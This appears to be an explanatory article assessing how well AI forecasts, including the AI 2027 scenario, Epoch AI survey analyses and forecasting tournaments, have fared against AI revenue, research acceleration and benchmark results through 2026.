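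AI revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. The scenario has the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion. It also wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would have brought the country's main AI projects together by mid-2026. The authors consider their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, although they suspect that they chose a poor survey question to measure it.

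The authors' grade for AI research has changed even more. In August, coding uplift was the measure furthest behind the scenario. In November, they concluded from METR's assessment that the overall acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of it. These are different quantities, but it isn't plausible that AI research went from far behind to ahead in three months. More likely, at least one of the estimates is badly wrong, and neither is a firm basis for grading the scenario.

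Naam scores *AI 2027* much lower because he looks at the work AI does inside companies. He calculates that the scenario overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Even if that length doubled every four months, closing the gap would take over two years. The scenario's authors had warned that the length of tasks AI can complete might differ considerably between benchmarks and real work.

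### What short-range scores imply for distant dates

Epoch AI compared the survey respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group forecast faster progress on benchmarks, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The second group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The 2025 scores therefore don't show which group to trust about the 2030s.

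Forecasters can also agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI's example is Lifland and Ege Erdil, who differ mainly about how much benchmark progress means. Suppose two people expect AI to master the existing benchmarks by 2028. One expects AGI a year later, in 2029. The other expects it in 2048, because they think learning on the job and physical skill will take another 20 years. If AI masters the benchmarks a year early, both should move their AGI dates a year earlier, to 2028 and 2047, which leaves them still 19 years apart.

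Converting a forecast's error into time shows how much it should change later forecasts. The 2025 revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, but revenue was growing 4.8-fold a year, so actual revenue was only about five months ahead of the forecast. A forecaster whose economic threshold is a fixed amount of revenue should move the date about five months earlier if nothing else has changed. Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026, more than three years ahead of his forecast. That is a good reason to expect faster AI progress in mathematics, but weaker evidence that AI will advance sooner across the whole economy.

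The correct forecasts about GDP and jobs are only weak evidence for late AGI dates, because many people who expect AGI within a few years also expected an ordinary economy in 2026. They disagree with economists about what happens after AI can do most work, and no short-range forecast scored so far has tested that.

Older tournaments also give little reason to trust one group's distant dates over another's. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that supplied inputs for Cotra's model, superforecasters and domain experts both did much better than educated members of the public. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the difference between the most and least accurate groups of tournament participants was small and not statistically significant. Individual forecasters also failed to beat simple rules that predicted no change or continued the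 current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The rules might therefore do worse if AI changed the world abruptly.

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found that the community only narrowly beat chance and did worse than it usually does on questions of this type. Most of the questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT appeared, and some had little to do with AI progress, such as those about the speed of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

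The AI Futures forecasters now think a company will likely have a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, provided nobody substantially slows development. If that condition holds and no company has one by then, this will count against their view, but not decisively, because they consider the outcome only likely. If development is deliberately and substantially slowed, the forecast can't be scored.
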